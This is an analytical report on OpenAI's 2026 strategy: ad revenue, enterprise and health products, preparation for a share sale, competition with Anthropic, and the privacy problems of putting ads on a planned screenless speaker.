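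Ads are one such way. The $1 billion a year that OpenAI announced in August is 2% of $50 billion, and the pace after Cyber Monday is 6%. Ad revenue was growing quickly while total revenue stayed flat, but it was too small to change the total much. In November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $12.5 billion below what it had expected, a gap more than six times the size of its ad business.

### Health, science and enterprise

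In January, Friar named health, science and enterprise as the main opportunities for practical adoption. Outsiders can follow revenue figures only for enterprise.

The enterprise growth followed the release of the GPT-5.6 models, wider use of the coding tool Codex and a new agent for companies called ChatGPT Work. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) also credits coding tools and ChatGPT Work with raising the business share of revenue above half ahead of schedule. OpenAI also cut prices aggressively. EconoTimes reported that in early December the company offered government agencies in California its enterprise plan with no monthly fee per user and half-price usage.

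OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January, nine days before it announced the ads. ChatGPT Health is a separate space in the app where people can connect their medical records and fitness data. OpenAI said that more than 230 million people, over a quarter of ChatGPT's users, asked it about health and wellness each week. The company launched a product for hospitals on 8 January and, later that month, released Prism, a free program that scientists can use to write research papers. It is hard to tell how much revenue these products bring in because the reported figures separate only consumers from businesses. A hospital's subscription, for example, would count as business revenue.

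Ads can't directly pay for much of this. OpenAI doesn't show them in conversations about health or on its enterprise plans. It doesn't ban them from conversations about science, but advertisers have little to sell to someone asking about protein folding.

Ads can still pay for these uses indirectly. Someone might ask about a rash on Monday and hotels in Lisbon on Tuesday, and a hotel ad would help cover the cost of both answers. This works only while people also use ChatGPT for things they might buy. It also gives OpenAI a financial reason to define "health" narrowly, because companies such as WeightWatchers would pay well to appear beside questions about weight. If OpenAI keeps ads out of more health conversations, other users and advertisers have to cover more of the cost of those conversations.

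### Paying for free use and reaching users directly

The most favorable account of the strategy is that ads pay for wide free use while devices give OpenAI a direct route to its users. OpenAI made the argument for ads itself in August, when it called advertising "one pillar" of its business, alongside subscriptions, enterprise products and developer access, and said it helped keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. The argument for devices comes mainly from Fortune's Herrera, who saw the hardware as a way to depend less on companies like Apple.

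The experience of Google and Meta suggests why a company that sells ads might also want its own device. Google bought the company behind Android in 2005, and Android phones later gave its search engine and ads a secure place on billions of devices. Google still had to pay to reach Apple's customers. Court documents showed that it paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to remain the default search engine in Apple's browser. Meta, which had no phone of its own, estimated that a change to Apple's privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion in ad sales that year.

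If OpenAI's ad business grew close to the $100 billion it has projected for 2030, it could face similar costs. A phone of its own would offer some protection. But OpenAI hasn't publicly given this as a reason for making devices, and at $2 billion a year its ad business is too small to justify a phone yet.

The 2026 figures only partly support the claim about free use, because ads pay for some of it but not yet all. Even at the Cyber Monday pace, ads would cover only about two-fifths of what each free user cost in 2025. They do reduce how much subscribers and investors have to contribute, and OpenAI made the free plan more generous while ad revenue was rising.

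The claim about direct access fits a phone much better than it fits the reported speaker. The speaker also couldn't carry any of the ads OpenAI now sells unless the company changed them.

### Raising money before a share sale

A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI needs money for computing and a good story for investors. John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise, comes closest to this view. In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026), he called OpenAI's August announcement "thirsty" and compared it with Google's path to its 2004 IPO. He thought Altman was hoping to follow the same path, though he didn't think history was repeating itself.

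OpenAI has been preparing for months to sell shares to the public. The Chinese news report *OpenAI首席财务官“放暖风”* (黄君芝, 2026) says the company filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June, and puts its valuation at $852 billion in late July. A confidential filing lets regulators review a company's documents before the public sees them. *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Friar told employees on 19 August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027," if not sooner. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that ads had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue.

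OpenAI clearly needs money. Forlini relayed reports that it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than planned, and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it is asking for. Anthropic had an easier time raising money. Its November share sale raised $81 billion, and by early December its shares were trading 45% above the price in that sale.

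OpenAI isn't about to run out of money. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at the 2026 rate if it is all cash, and less if it includes other assets. OpenAI's payments for computing are also due to rise sharply by 2028.

Ads bring in little cash compared with OpenAI's losses. Revenue of $2 billion a year is $500 million a quarter, which would cover about four days of the third quarter's adjusted operating loss. Ads could matter much more for OpenAI's valuation. In July investors valued the company at 17 times the $50 billion of annualized revenue it had by September. At that multiple, $2 billion of ad revenue would add $34 billion to the company's value. Investors might pay a higher multiple for ad revenue if they expect it to keep growing, or a lower one if they doubt that the December pace will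 last.

Friar's choice of figures is consistent with this motive, since she gave a $3 billion run rate just after one of the biggest shopping days of the year, when it would look most impressive. But if OpenAI had wanted only to impress investors, it would have had reasons to start the ads sooner. Altman delayed them in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT, and OpenAI has since kept them out of health and political conversations that advertisers would have paid for. The share sale probably explains the publicity around the ads better than the decision to run them.

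OpenAI's need for money in 2026 explains the speaker less well than it explains the ads. The speaker adds to that need, because OpenAI has to pay for engineers, parts and lawyers long before it sells one. An impressive unveiling could still help a share sale in 2027, since investors may care more about what a new product could become than about its first year of sales. A failed launch just before the sale would hurt it. Battelle's comparison with Google is also limited here, because Google was already profitable when it went public and earned nearly all its revenue from ads.

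### A distraction from business customers?

Landymore takes the harshest view. He says Anthropic runs a leaner operation and dominates the market for business customers, while OpenAI's "more scattershot approach" has hurt its brand and sales. On this view, ads and devices give OpenAI two more things to do while Anthropic takes the most valuable customers.

The main evidence against him is that OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter, when the company also took its ads into Europe and reportedly settled the design of its speaker. Total sales had stopped growing by November but had not fallen. Ads and business products can also grow at the same time because they mostly need different staff and serve different customers.

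Anthropic was still ahead in the third quarter, with $16.96 billion of revenue compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. Part of that $7 billion gap comes from how the two companies count partner sales. Restating OpenAI's annualized revenue by Anthropic's method raised it from $50 billion to $70 billion. The same adjustment would raise OpenAI's quarterly revenue to about $14 billion and cut the gap to roughly $3 billion. Both companies' revenue grew by almost half that quarter, so Anthropic's lead was not widening in percentage terms.

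The difference in losses is much larger. Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was $567 million. OpenAI's much larger number of free users accounts for some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Free users cost OpenAI about $4 billion in computing in 2025, or $1 billion a quarter. Even if that cost had tripled, it would be less than a third of the adjusted loss. Research and training are more likely to account for the rest, and OpenAI would have to pay for those even if it served only businesses.

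OpenAI's decisions support Landymore's argument more than its revenue does. When Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025, he treated advertising as competing with ChatGPT for the company's attention. 黄君芝 reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told employees the company had to catch up with Anthropic in coding. Taylor was encouraged by the growth of Codex, and said some users of Anthropic's coding tool were looking for alternatives after receiving very large bills.

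OpenAI's emphasis changed during the year. In March it stepped back from handling purchases inside ChatGPT. By summer it was focusing on coding tools and agents for businesses, and cutting prices to win customers. In December its spokespeople named advertising and cybersecurity as growing businesses, neither of which had been on Friar's list in January. The cybersecurity products belong to a program called Daybreak. The December statements didn't mention health or science, but journalists may have quoted only part of what OpenAI told them, so the omission doesn't mean the company has given up on either.

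Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much faster its business revenue would have grown without ads and hardware. The best evidence would be where it has moved its most experienced engineers and scarce computing capacity, but OpenAI doesn't publish either. A hardware group of more than 400 people is a real cost. But if training problems made GPT-6.2 disappoint customers, product designers working on a speaker probably could not have fixed them.

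### Ads on a device with no screen

The two plans could also conflict. OpenAI's promise to keep ads separate from answers relies partly on showing them in a labeled box, but the reported speaker has no screen to display one.

A spoken ad would be much harder to ignore than a box below an answer, which people can skip without reading. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 20-word ad takes about eight seconds, and the listener has to wait for it to finish or interrupt it. The same voice would probably give the answer and read the ad, so a listener who missed the word "sponsored" might mistake the ad for advice. OpenAI could mark ads with a different voice or a sound, but it would need to test whether people notice.

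Google has already had trouble with something similar. In March 2017, some of its Home speakers ended their summary of the owner's day by mentioning that Disney's new *Beauty and the Beast* was opening in cinemas. Owners complained, Google said it wasn't an ad, and the message soon disappeared.

Amazon has more experience with ads on devices. Its Echo speakers play audio ads on some free music services, where listeners already expect ads between songs, as on the radio. Some of these ads let listeners ask Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to add the product to their cart. Amazon has been more cautious about ads in Alexa's own answers, and it shows more conventional ads on its Echo Show screens. In July 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said conversations with the newer Alexa+ could eventually include ads that help people discover products.

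Amazon also uses some of people's activity on its speakers to choose ads elsewhere. It said in 2022 that if someone asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that purchase or song can influence the ads they see on Amazon and other websites. This may be a more important precedent for OpenAI than spoken ads, because a speaker that played no ads could still help OpenAI sell them. If data from the speaker showed that someone was planning a kitchen renovation, ChatGPT could show an ad for tiles on that person's phone the next day.

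OpenAI has announced no plans for ads on its devices, and no rules about using audio or images from them to choose ads in ChatGPT. Its existing privacy principle does not stop its own software from using conversations to target ads. A camera at home would make this more serious because it could record more than what users choose to type into ChatGPT, such as a worn-out sofa, empty bottles or a visitor who never agreed to OpenAI's terms.

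Several people may also share one speaker. ChatGPT's ads are meant for adults, but a parent might ask the speaker a question while a child is in the room, and both would hear the ad. OpenAI could use the reported facial recognition to withhold ads when a child is present, but that would require scanning the child's face. Personalized ads could also reveal private information. If someone had asked ChatGPT about engagement rings, a spoken ad from a jeweler might spoil the surprise for their partner.

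OpenAI could most simply avoid these problems by keeping ads off the speaker and paying for its computing through subscriptions. Someone who spends $300 or more on a device is more likely than the average free user to pay for Plus, which already has no ads. An ad-free speaker would also suit Altman's promise of a device as calm as a cabin by a lake.

But that choice would limit how much the speaker could help the rest of the business. The speaker would serve paying customers rather than the non-paying users whom ads target, and more conversations on it would create no more space for ads. OpenAI already has more ad space than it can sell, so the company would give up little for now. The choice would be harder with a phone, which has a screen, would produce far more information about its owner, and could carry the same ads ChatGPT shows today.
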